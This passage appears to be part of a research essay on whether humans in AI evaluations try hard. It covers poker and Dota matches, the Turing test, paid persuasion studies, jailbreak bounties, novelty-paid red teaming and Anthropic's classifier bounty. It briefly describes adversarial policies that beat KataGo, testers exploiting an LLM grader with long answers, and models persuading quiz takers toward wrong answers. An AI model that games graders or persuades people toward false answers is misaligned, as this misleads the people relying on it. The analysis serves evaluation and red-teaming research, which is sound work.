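| How the humans shared it | C$5,000, C$2,500 and C$1,250 to the top three finishers | $20,000 each, and the rest according to each player's lead over the worst human | $0.40 to $1.60 per hand, depending on performance |
| Prize money per person per hand | C$0.20 | $1.67 | $1.00 |
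| Program's winning margin | 486 | 147 | 48 |

The 22 people who left the DeepStack match early had lost an average of about 740 per hand, almost what they would have lost by folding every hand. The 11 who finished lost 394 per hand. Some of those who left may have done so because they were losing badly, and some may never have cared much about the match. The scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Two of the finishers lost more than 1,000 per hand, so a heavy loss doesn't prove that someone wasn't trying.

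Even when only the finishers are counted, DeepStack's margin is many times larger than what professionals consider sizeable. But the three prizewinners lost at rates of only 70, 126 and 139, and the smallest of these losses could be due to chance in an even match. Prizewinners are bound to look better than average, so this comparison favours the humans. DeepStack was very probably better than these opponents as a group, though the 486 may reflect their motivation as much as the program's skill. Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents, unlike those of Libratus, did not specialise in the two-player game.

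### What a prize for the top places rewards

Someone can try hard to win a prize without playing their best poker. Suppose a player can play either carefully or wildly against a stronger program. Careful play reliably loses 100 per hand. Wild play wins 200 in one match out of five and loses 900 in the other four, for an average loss of 680.

If a C$2,500 prize is likely to require a score above zero, wild play wins it a fifth of the time and is worth C$500 on average, while careful play never wins it. If every player therefore plays wildly, the program's margin rises from 100 to 680, although the players are as skilled as before and are doing what the prize rewards. Paying people in proportion to their scores would favour careful play, which has the better average score.

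Moravčík and colleagues reduced this problem by announcing in advance that they would rank players on a score that removes much of the luck. On chips alone, the player who finished eighth would have come second, and the winner of the third prize would have come seventh. But the adjusted score didn't give players who had fallen far behind a reason to continue, which may be why so many left.

The Libratus rule had a milder version of the same flaw. Whoever finished last got $20,000 no matter how badly they played, so a player in last place could gamble without risking any more money.

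Brown and Sandholm ran a second Pluribus match in which two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000. The researchers adjusted the scores for luck and didn't tell either player how the other was doing, so they argue that neither had a reason to take more or fewer risks than usual. One of them, Chris Ferguson, tended to fold in unfamiliar situations and lost at a rate of 25, compared with 40 for Darren Elias, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, a player could earn the bonus by losing more slowly than the other, without looking for a way to beat the program.

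None of these rules paid the humans more as a group for beating the program. The four specialists would have shared $200,000 even if Libratus had won every hand. They also had a financial reason to keep discoveries to themselves, because helping a colleague could reduce their own share.

The specialists cooperated anyway. According to Brown and Sandholm, they coordinated their bets to probe for weaknesses, used computers to analyse hands for hours a day and brought in outsiders to help. This is better evidence of effort than the prize money, and it suggests that they cared about their reputations or wanted to win. It also makes Libratus's victory the most convincing of the three as a win against people who were trying.

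Still, the professionals could not lose their own money, as they can in an ordinary game. Jason Les, one of the four, said in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, published by HPCwire, that players usually have to pay a lot for this kind of experience, but "at least I'm not losing any money".

### OpenAI Five's public matches

In April 2019, OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The program had just beaten the world champions. OpenAI wanted to find out how far people could exploit its weaknesses or otherwise beat it reliably (OpenAI, 2019).

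Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 human teams. In 3,140 of its 7,215 wins, the humans abandoned the game, sometimes straight after the teams chose their characters. Excluding the abandoned games lowers the win rate only to 99.0%, but in more than two fifths of all the games, the humans quit before they had tried everything they could.

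Nobody knows why most of these people played. The day after the champions' defeat, Irpan (2019) predicted that every professional team would try to beat the program for fun. A team could get free publicity by winning consistently, and wouldn't have to tell anyone if it failed. Irpan also expected somebody to find a simple trick that the program handled badly.

Only 29 teams won a game, and they won 42 games in total. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that these teams won 24% of their games. That implies they played about 175 games, or six per team. The other teams averaged just over two. Persistence may have led to the wins, or a first win may have encouraged a team to keep playing.

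One team won ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports, it avoided fights, used invisibility, which the program handled poorly, and attacked the buildings. Other players compiled the program's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord. OpenAI had switched off the program's learning during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a team that found a weakness could keep using it. The poker specialists didn't have this advantage. Libratus tracked which bet sizes they used most and improved its responses overnight, so their search for weaknesses helped to fix them.

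Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that the event had tested the program with "the entire Internet trying to break it", and that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats ordinary game bots. It is plausible that nobody found one, but Brockman exaggerated how hard people tried, since most teams played only a couple of games and many gave up partway through. The win rate for teams seriously looking for weaknesses was probably between 0.6%, the rate for all teams, and 24%, the rate for teams that won at least once. The 24% figure is too high because it excludes teams that looked for weaknesses but never won.

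### Playing well and looking for a flaw

Berner and colleagues opened the program to the public because they didn't think one match against champions could show how it would handle unusual play. Later research on the board game Go showed they were right to separate beating champions from handling unusual play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs didn't play Go well, but they won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. The weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack.

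A Go professional trying as hard as possible to play well would have been unlikely to find this strategy, because good players don't normally play that way. So an hour of that professional's play can have an effort fraction close to 1 for the claim that KataGo plays better than people, but close to 0 for the claim that people can't beat it. A larger prize for good play wouldn't raise the second fraction.

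Moravčík and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show how a match result can hide a weakness. Someone who almost always plays rock will break even on average against someone who chooses at random, but anyone who notices the habit can beat that player almost every time. The researchers looked for such weaknesses in DeepStack with a separate program that searches for profitable responses to a poker strategy. It beat several earlier poker programs by more than 3,000 milli-big-blinds per hand, over four times what they would have lost by always folding, but found no weakness in DeepStack. A more thorough search might have found one, but this still tested for weaknesses more directly than the matches against 33 professionals did.

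The two kinds of effort can overlap. According to Communications of the ACM, finding weaknesses was the professionals' basic strategy against Libratus. They had 120,000 hands to do it, while the typical Dota team had two games. Brown and Sandholm note that top players lost to the Dota and StarCraft programs at first, but that people learned to beat these programs with experience against them. Even the best-motivated humans may therefore lose early only because they haven't had time to study their opponent.

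### Judges and witnesses in the Turing test

A three-party Turing test needs effort from two people. A judge exchanges text messages with a human witness and a machine, then decides which is the human. The judge has to ask revealing questions, and the witness has to come across as a person. If either is careless, the machine is more likely to pass.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such games with 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers. Games lasted up to five minutes and had a median of eight messages. The Prolific workers received $13.75 for a session of about 50 minutes. Jones and Bergen left the effect of incentives to future work.

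| Machine | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a shy young person who likes internet culture | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with the same persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, but few did either. Someone could reasonably object that a machine will pass easily if judges spend five minutes making small talk.

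Jones and Bergen reply that Turing suggested a five-minute test, and that judges were attentive enough to reject ELIZA most of the time. They also point out that a machine would succeed 50% of the time if judges were guessing, while GPT-4.5 succeeded 73% of the time. They accept that longer tests might be harder to pass and that incentives might make judges more discerning.

Their reply deals well with judges who guess. Random guesses pull every machine's score towards 50%, so without them GPT-4.5 would have scored even higher. But the ELIZA result is weaker evidence that judges were paying attention than it looks. ELIZA would score 23% if 46% of verdicts were random guesses and attentive judges never chose it. The actual share of guesses was probably lower, because some judges said they chose ELIZA for being ruder or more sarcastic than they expected an AI to be.

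The reply is less convincing when applied to judges who pay attention but ask easy questions. A judge who only makes small talk can recognize ELIZA as a machine, because it barely holds a conversation, and still mistake a fluent model for a person. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and how much judges knew about language models, so recruiting better-informed judges might not have helped. Rewarding correct verdicts might have encouraged judges to ask harder questions.

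Low effort by the human witnesses could have helped GPT-4.5 even more directly. A bored witness who types short, flat replies can seem less human than a lively machine, which would push the machine's score above 50%. The successful persona also included an instruction not to try very hard to seem human, so in a sense the model was imitating an unmotivated participant. The transcripts are public, but it would be hard to tell from them whether a witness who wrote dull replies was making little effort or normally writes that way.

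Undergraduates chose the persona version of GPT-4.5 over the real person in 69% of games, and Prolific workers did so in 76%. For Llama with the persona, the figures were 45% and 65%. Jones and Bergen suggest that students had an advantage because they could ask each other about campus life. The students may also have cared more about getting the answer right, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

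As with METR's trend, weak effort by the judges affects the comparison between machines less than the finding that GPT-4.5 passed. That finding shows that GPT-4.5 can pass for human with ordinary people in a short, casual chat, which is worrying enough if the chat is a scam. It doesn't establish whether GPT-4.5 could have fooled judges who had a large sum at stake and an hour to question it.

### Persuaders who earned money for success

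Experiments comparing how well AI and people persuade others have produced conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to the context of each study. Human motivation could be part of the reason, since many experiments don't reward people for persuading anyone.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tried to remove this weakness. They recruited 1,242 people on Prolific and made 354 of them persuaders. The others took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, and some chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. On each question, the persuader had to argue for a randomly chosen answer, which could be right or wrong. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker picked that answer,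 and quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude led by 3.5 percentage points when arguing for correct answers and by 10.3 when arguing for wrong ones. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers.

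The paid human persuaders clearly made some effort. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. A human persuader arguing for the right answers raised this to 78%, and one arguing for the wrong answers lowered it to 62%. With Claude as the persuader, the figures were 82% and 55%. Human persuaders were as effective on the last question as on the first, so there is no sign that they lost interest. Claude's advantage shrank by about a point per question as quiz takers learned to distrust it.

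On the other hand, the human persuaders averaged only 14 words per question, while Claude averaged 70. This could mean that the humans weren't trying very hard, but people also type more slowly than a model and may prefer to be brief in a chat. It is also unclear whether longer messages would have helped. When Liu and colleagues analysed several features of the text together, only Claude's heavier use of words like "completely" and "totally" helped explain its lead.

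The bonus makes it less likely that Claude won only because its human rivals didn't care, but it doesn't rule this out. Claude's overall lead is about three quarters of an answer in a ten-question quiz. If each success paid 50 cents, a persuader who worked hard enough to match Claude would earn about 38 cents more per quiz. Many people would reasonably decide that wasn't worth the effort. A much larger bonus might motivate them, but it wouldn't give them the skills of trained negotiators or salespeople.

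All the human persuaders were eligible for the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made them try harder. Liu and colleagues could find out by randomly offering each persuader no bonus, the original bonus or one ten times as large. If the group offered the largest bonus did no better than the others, weak motivation would be a much less likely explanation for Claude's lead. If that group caught up with Claude, the original bonus was too small to get the persuaders' best effort.

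## Which payments make people try?

Liu and colleagues paid their persuaders for each success, but whether such a bonus is large enough depends on how much an extra hour of work adds to a person's expected pay. Economists have a simple model of this choice. A tester chooses an amount of effort, a, at a cost of c(a) in time, tiredness and other work given up. The tester receives a flat payment w whatever happens and a bonus B for success, which has probability p(a). A tester who cares only about money and effort picks a to maximise:

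w + B·p(a) − c(a)

Without a bonus, extra effort adds to the cost but not to the pay, so the tester does the least that the organiser will accept. With a bonus, it is worth working harder until a little more effort costs as much as it adds to expected pay:

B·p′(a) = c′(a)

Here p′(a) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of success, and c′(a) is what that extra effort costs the person. The flat payment doesn't appear in this condition, so in this model raising it doesn't make people work harder once they have joined, though it may attract better people. Real people also care about their reputation and doing a good job, so many work harder than the model predicts.

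### Bounties on systems that look unbreakable

Suppose working h hours costs a tester h² dollars in total. The tenth hour then costs about $20 and the thirtieth about $60. Later hours cost more because people give up spare evenings before they give up paid work. The organiser offers $30,000 for a universal jailbreak, and the tester thinks each hour adds the same small amount to the chance of finding one.

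| Chance of success the tester expects from each hour | Hours worth working |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 30 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 7.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 (nine minutes) |

A bounty therefore attracts almost no effort from each tester when testers believe the system is unbreakable. This is the main weakness of paying only for success. Because effort depends on what testers believe, a weak system with a reputation for strength gets as little from each of them as a strong one. If 400 people each spent an hour and a half on such a system, the organiser could report 600 hours of testing, even though nobody had come close to finishing an attack that takes 20 hours to learn.

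An unsuccessful bounty can also make people try less hard at the next one. If a company announces that testers spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, future testers have a reason to lower their estimate of p.

Raising the prize to $600,000 would bring the tester who expects a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning per hour back to working 30 hours. If that estimate is right, the organiser would expect to pay $1,800 per tester, the same as with a $30,000 prize and a 1 in 500 chance per hour. But the organiser would need to have $600,000 available, and many people would rather have a certain $1,800 than a 0.3% chance of $600,000.

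Organisers can instead pay for time, as Anthropic did when it turned the private Fable 5 bounty into hourly work. They can also pay for partial progress, which testers are more likely to make. Both methods solve the problem of a tiny chance of success, but people can game them in other ways.

### What each kind of payment encourages

| Payment | What it encourages | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
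| Hourly wage | Staying on the job | Work slowly, or do something else while the clock runs |
| Fixed fee per task | Finishing tasks | Do each one as carelessly as the organiser will accept |
| Bonus for success | Getting the result that the organiser measures | Cheat, choose easy targets, or satisfy the measure without doing what it stands for |
| Bonus for speed | Finishing early | Guess, or abandon anything that looks slow |
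| Tournament | Beating the other participants | Gamble when behind, coast when ahead, and keep useful discoveries secret |
| Open bounty | Reporting anything that might earn a reward | Send many weak reports, or sell a serious finding elsewhere |

Some of this behaviour has already come up, including the crowdworkers who resubmitted nearly identical attacks for a fixed fee and the METR contractors who could gain by guessing quickly. A speed bonus is especially risky in red teaming. If only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, testers do best to try familiar tricks first, and a slow, original attack isn't worth the risk of earning nothing.

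Unlike a bounty, a tournament gives testers a reason to work even if they think a full break is impossible, because the organiser pays a prize for the best attempt whether or not anybody breaks the system completely. The organiser needs a way to rank partial progress, since there is no winner if everybody scores zero.

A tournament motivates people most when they have similar ability. If a day's extra work would raise a tester's chance of winning a $5,000 prize from 50% to 60%, that day is worth $500. Against a much stronger rival, the same work might raise the chance only from 5% to 6%, which is worth $50, and the rival can also skip the extra work with little risk. Prizes for several places or separate contests for beginners and experts would help, although, as the poker matches showed, prizes for top places can also reward reckless play.

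### How much difference small bonuses make

*ChatBench*'s two pilots are a rare test of bonuses in an AI evaluation. In the second pilot, *ChatBench* paid the 60 participants $0.10 per correct answer, up to $1.30, on top of the $5 that everyone received for about 25 minutes' work. Accuracy was higher than in the first pilot in 19 of 27 comparisons, but it rose by only about three percentage points overall.

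The model predicts a small effect. If two more minutes of thought raised a participant's chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points, they would earn an extra 2.5 cents on average, or 75 cents an hour. They could earn about $12 an hour by finishing quickly and starting another study with similar pay. The participants who tried harder probably did so because they wanted to do well, or because they took the bonus as a sign that accuracy mattered.

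The pilots are also weaker evidence than 19 out of 27 suggests. The researchers ran them one after the other and didn't randomly assign people to them, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 27 comparisons came from three sets of mathematics questions, three models and three ways of answering. The same people contributed to several comparisons, so the comparisons aren't independent.

The researchers hoped to see a small gain in accuracy, because a bonus for correct answers also rewards looking them up, and a large gain might have meant that people were cheating. They made participants promise not to use outside tools and stopped them from copying the question text. An organiser who raises a bonus also has to tighten such precautions, because the reward for cheating rises by the same amount.

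Larger stakes can have more effect, though not on everyone. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, gave pupils in the United States and Shanghai a 25-question mathematics test. Just before it began, they gave some of the American pupils $25 in cash and told them they would lose $1 for each question they didn't answer correctly. Some pupils in Shanghai got an equivalent offer. The pupils had no time to study, so any improvement had to come from effort during the test.

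The American pupils did substantially better with money at stake, while those in Shanghai did about the same, probably because they were already trying. The researchers estimated that if all American pupils responded this way, the United States would rise from 36th to 19th in an international ranking of mathematics scores. An unpaid test can therefore underestimate one group's ability much more than another's, and a model that outscores both groups on such a test may have outscored only one of them at its best.

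Whether a bonus makes people try depends on how they earn it as well as on its size. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed payment in 97 studies of people making decisions with AI. One study paid $1 for finishing, plus a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65%. Participants who are sure of passing 65%, or sure of missing it, earn nothing more by trying harder, even though the bonus is five times the basic pay. Paying a little for each correct answer gives everyone some reason to keep trying.

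Of the 97 studies, 52 mention a bonus, but only 12 discuss how payment might have affected their results. Among the few that deliberately varied the stakes, some found an effect and others didn't. Since the tasks and the outcomes also varied, the review gives little guidance on how large a bonus needs to be.

### Bonuses that everyone received

To pay a bonus for good work, someone has to judge the work. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) asked programmers to solve a problem alone and then revise their solution using AI-generated code. They offered £2.60 for taking part and another £1 for high-quality code, but paid everyone the extra £1 because they found it hard to judge quality objectively.

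Every participant heard the same promise, so the study can't show whether it made anyone try harder, but it didn't persuade everyone. Li and colleagues kept 173 of 251 responses, after removing those from people who seemed to have sought outside help and those with code too simple to be a serious attempt. One person, asked to write a program that checks whether some data is valid, submitted code that always reported the data as valid.

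Kaur and colleagues describe another study that promised $2 to at least the most thorough half of its participants and then paid all of them. Participants in a single study cannot know in advance that everyone will be paid, but many people on these platforms take part in many studies. If they come to expect the bonus regardless of what they do, p′(a) falls to zero and the bonus becomes part of the flat wage.

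Organisers who can't judge every submission could judge a random sample and pay more for good work in it. For example, instead of promising £1 to each of 251 people, Li and colleagues could have had experts examine 25 random submissions and paid £10 for each good one. The average bonus for good code would have been about the same, and the experts would have had a tenth of the work. Some of the studies in Kaur and colleagues' review similarly picked one of a participant's answers at random and paid a bonus if it was correct.

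### Paying for one goal at the expense of another

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strongly rewarding those parts can draw effort away from the rest. A teacher paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. If the unmeasured parts matter enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage, which doesn't draw effort away from them.

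Red teaming has this problem because organisers can count successful attacks much more easily than they can tell whether testers looked in new places. Organisers can also measure novelty and pay for it. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) reports two experiments that tried this with people recruited on Prolific, 521 in April 2025 and 554 in July.

Participants held three conversations with a small language model from Mistral and tried to make it produce harassing messages. A program immediately scored each reply for harassment, from 0 to 1. It also gave each reply a novelty score, based on how much its meaning differed from that of every earlier reply. A control group earned a bonus in proportion to the harassment score, while the other group earned one in proportion to the harassment score multiplied by the novelty score.

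Novelty ran from 0 to 1 in the first experiment, so the novelty group could earn at most as much as the control group for an equally harassing reply. In the second, it ran from 1 to 2, so the novelty group earned at least as much. A reply with a harassment score of 0.8 and an original novelty score of 0.3 would earn these shares of the bonus:

| | Control group | Novelty group |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.80 | 0.24 |
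| Second experiment | 0.80 | 1.04 |

Rehse and colleagues scored the groups on harassment multiplied by novelty, the same measure the novelty group was paid for. The control group still scored higher on average in both experiments (p = 0.025 and p = 0.037). These p-values come from one-sided tests in the opposite direction to what the researchers predicted, so they are weaker evidence than they look, but the difference was in the same direction in both experiments.

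The novelty group's best replies were only slightly more novel, and its members were clearly worse at getting the model to produce harassment. Lower pay could explain this in the first experiment, where novelty scores below 1 reduced the reward for harassment. It can't easily explain the second, where the novelty group earned more than the control group for any given increase in harassment. The two groups also sent similar numbers of messages in both experiments. Most likely, people found it hard to pursue both goals at once.

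People paid for novelty wrote more varied messages, but the model's replies weren't consistently more varied. Among replies above a minimum level of harassment, however, Rehse and colleagues found that the novelty group's were significantly more novel. An organiser might therefore do better to pay for novelty only once an attack has worked, or to assign people to different areas and pay them for success there.

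The first experiment also shows that a payment scheme can look efficient just because it pays less for the same reply. The novelty group produced more novel harassment per pound of bonus than the control group, but its formula guaranteed lower pay for the same reply. In the second experiment, which used a more generous formula, the novelty group produced less per pound than the control group.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

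Bug bounties for ordinary software offer evidence about much larger sums. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for the least important category of targets unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared reports from the 18 months before the change with those from the six months after it, covering 957 separate bugs found by 487 people.

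The programme received about 13 more bugs a month than before, an increase of 37%. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good increased proportionally much more, from 1.5 a month to 4.7, and the average reward for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. The programme also received three more bugs a month in the most important targets. There was no significant change in any type of bug at two other Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same.

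Economists measure such responses by elasticity, the percentage change in supply divided by the percentage change in price. The elasticity for the exceptional reports was 1.34, so their number rose proportionally more than the reward did. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.36 to 5.39, because such reports are rare. For bugs of high or critical severity, the elasticity was only 0.24: a 230% rise in the average reward brought 55% more of them.

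Some of the increase came from existing participants who shifted to more valuable bugs. Medium-value bugs made up a smaller share of reports, which is the diversion of effort that Holmström and Milgrom described, but here Google wanted it. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, although a few of them were unusually productive. The data don't include hours worked, so Wang and colleagues can't tell whether these newcomers tried harder than earlier ones or were more skilled.

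This is good evidence that a large enough reward can change what skilled people work on. It isn't a randomised experiment, and something else could have changed in July 2024, though the two unchanged programmes make that less likely. The results may not carry over to a safeguard that seems unbreakable. People who search Google's products know there are bugs to find, but testers who think a jailbreak is impossible don't expect effort to help. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Ho and colleagues (2015), in which larger bonuses worked if crowdworkers believed that effort would improve their results.

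### How Anthropic changed its terms

Anthropic tried to correct its own payment rules across two programmes for testing its classifiers (filters that block harmful requests and answers). *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a programme in which the company accepted 405 of 800 applicants and gave them ten forbidden questions. It paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the attack got the model to answer. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points for detail as the average answer from a model without safeguards.

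Anthropic paid $95,000, of which almost $3,000 was for answering surveys. The rewards come to about $20 an hour over the estimated 4,720 hours of red teaming, or between $12 and $28 using the published interval for the hours. Even $28 is far below Schneier's 1998 rate of $125. Participants may have hoped to earn much more, or had reasons other than money.

The best reports mostly exploited the scoring. A language model awarded points by comparing each answer with a list of expected details, so some participants obtained answers that scored well simply because they were very long. The researchers think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. Participants were working hard at what Anthropic paid for, but this no longer matched what it wanted to know.

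Partway through the later campaigns that Cunningham and colleagues describe, Anthropic changed the terms:

| | Earlier programme | Revised terms |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum reward | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Detail needed for an answer to count | Half that of an unguarded model | Half that of an unguarded model |
| Extra for more detail | None reported | 5% for each additional answer with at least three quarters of the detail |
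| Attacks that work on only some questions | Paid by number of questions answered | Paid less than before, with more for universal attacks |

Paying less for partial success can encourage testers to pursue complete success. Imagine a tester with an attack that works on six questions out of ten, who thinks another 50 hours would give a one-in-ten chance of making it work on all of them. If each question is worth $1,500, success would add $6,000, so the extra work pays $12 an hour on average. If the partial attack is worth $3,000 and one that works on all ten questions is worth $35,000, success would add $32,000, so the same work pays $64 an hour.

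The drawback is that people who doubt they can find a universal attack now have less reason to take part, and anyone who finds a partial attack has less reason to report it. The organiser may lose useful information about small weaknesses and some of the best evidence that people were trying. Nobody can tell from the results whether the revised terms increased effort, because Anthropic changed the safeguards and half the questions at the same time.

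Anthropic also replaced general credits for its models with free access to the model being tested, partly to prevent misuse. Credits are a form of payment that people can collect without doing any red teaming.

### The cost of reading the reports

A bounty can attract too many reports even when it attracts too little effort from serious testers. The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, began paying for security bugs in 2019. According to a summary on the website CoClaw, the programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000, an average of a little more than $1,150 per vulnerability.

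By July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had described real vulnerabilities. Three or four members of the seven-person security team reviewed each report, and each of them spent between 30 minutes and three hours on it. That works out to between 1.5 and 12 hours for a typical report, and between 30 and 240 hours for every real vulnerability. At $50 an hour, even 30 hours of review would cost more than the average reward.

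AI tools caused much of this by letting people write plausible reports with almost no effort. Suppose that a report has one chance in a thousand of earning $1,150. Its expected value is $1.15, which is too little for a day's research but enough for a minute with a chatbot. A bounty on a strong system fails because p is tiny and each attempt takes a lot of work. Opening a bounty to automated reports makes it fail for a different reason, since reports then take so little work that even a tiny p is enough to make people submit them.

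Curl stopped paying bounties for reports at the end of January 2026, after its leader, Daniel Stenberg, had tried several deterrents. LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

The events that followed are harder to interpret. *curl security moves again* (2026) announced that from 1 March the project would again take reports through HackerOne, still without rewards. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) said that by April the junk reports had stopped, and 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities. Yet reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that the team received more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed, and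 was under more pressure than ever.

So people kept sending reports without being paid, and the reports got better. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who only wanted the money. But AI tools had improved a great deal by then, and people working on more than twenty other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so better tools probably explain much of the change.

Google's experience suggests that improved tools haven't solved the problem for programmes that pay. In October 2026, the company stopped accepting reports about vulnerabilities in its own products through its open-source bounty, one of the two programmes Wang and colleagues used for comparison. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers. Google had already warned in March about a surge of reports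 that included imaginary bugs, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). The contrast with curl fits the idea that rewards attract junk reports, but Google's programme and curl's differ in too many ways to settle it.

Anthropic limited this cost by choosing its participants and having a language model do the grading, but this led people to target the grader. An organiser could also require a small deposit and return it for any report made in good faith. With a $20 deposit, people would lose money on average by submitting reports with a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning a payment, while careful testers would get their deposits back. The deposit would also deter some people with little money or little trust in the organiser, including a few who could have found something.

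## Can effort be measured from logs, time and self-reports?

However an organiser pays its testers, it still has to find out how much work they did. It can check logs of their queries and when they sent them, and it can ask the testers how long they worked. Anthropic published an unusually full account of how it used these sources to estimate the hours worked in the first bounty on its classifiers.

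### Who counts as taking part

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues explain that Anthropic tried to select for effort before the programme began. Applicants answered open-ended questions, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Nearly all of the 405 people Anthropic invited had scored highly.

The researchers estimate that 183 people, fewer than half of the participants, were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Someone who sends a query every 30 seconds can send 15 queries in under eight minutes.

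The rule about blocks could hardly distinguish red teamers from people who wanted free access to a model for their own work, because this early system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. If each query had a 44% chance of being refused, someone who sent 15 harmless queries would be blocked at least three times about 99% of the time. The rule did exclude people who barely logged in. It might also have excluded those using the model for their own work if the filter had rarely blocked questions unrelated to weapons, as it should.

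### Turning queries into hours

To estimate hours, Sharma and colleagues divided time into buckets of equal length. They assumed that a person worked through the whole of any bucket in which they sent at least one query, and did nothing in the others:

estimated hours = length of a bucket × number of buckets with a query

The result depends heavily on the length of a bucket. Suppose a tester sends queries at 10:02, 10:04, 10:31 and 11:50:

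| Length of a bucket | Buckets with a query | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 | 15 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2 | 2 hours |

The log is consistent with all three estimates because the tester may have gone for a walk between queries or spent the whole time working out what to try next.

The researchers used a survey to choose the bucket length. Partway through the programme, they offered active participants $50 to report their hours, told them the payment didn't depend on the answer, and received 69 responses. They chose the length that brought the respondents' estimated total closest to their reported total. Applying it to everyone's logs gave an estimate of 4,720 hours.

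A different set of 69 people would have given a different bucket length. To see how much this mattered, the researchers used a bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. They drew 69 responses at random from the original 69, allowing repeats, and recalculated the total. They did this 100,000 times and looked at how much the totals varied.

They also tested whether the spread was wide enough. They split the responses into groups of 45 and 24 in 1,000 different ways, each time fitting the bucket length to the larger group and using it to predict the smaller group's reported hours. An ordinary 90% interval would run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the bootstrap totals, but the researchers had to widen it to about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile for it to contain the reported hours in 90% of the splits. The simple bootstrap interval was much too narrow, probably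 because people differ in how long they think between queries. The published interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours includes this correction, and the paper's summary gives only "over 3,000" hours.

Dividing 4,720 hours by 183 active users gives about 26 hours each, or 18 to 41 using the ends of the interval. Over a two-month programme, 26 hours is about three hours a week. Attackers who later found a universal jailbreak of similar safeguards reported needing about as long, 27 hours on average.

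Individual hours probably differed widely from the average. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise with crowdworkers, about 15% of participants produced 80% of the attacks. If hours were as uneven here, 28 people would have worked about 135 hours each and the other 155 about six hours each. Most of the active users would then have stopped long before they had much chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

### Why 4,720 may be too high

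Sharma and colleagues warn that people may overstate their hours. If all the respondents reported 25% more than they worked, the researchers would have chosen longer buckets to match, and the total would be roughly 25% too high. The true figure would be nearer 3,800. The interval doesn't account for this error, because every bootstrap sample contains the same exaggeration, and so do the responses the researchers used to check it.

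The people who answered the survey may also have been unusually committed. If they often spent 20 minutes planning a query while the others mostly pasted in prompts from the internet, buckets long enough to include that planning would overestimate how much time the others spent thinking.

A script left running overnight can also inflate the estimate by filling every time bucket until morning. To check for this, the researchers removed queries that arrived at more than 1.5 times the fastest manual rate, and their estimate changed by less than 150 hours. Fast scripts therefore had little effect on the total, but this filter would not remove queries from a script that sent one every few minutes.

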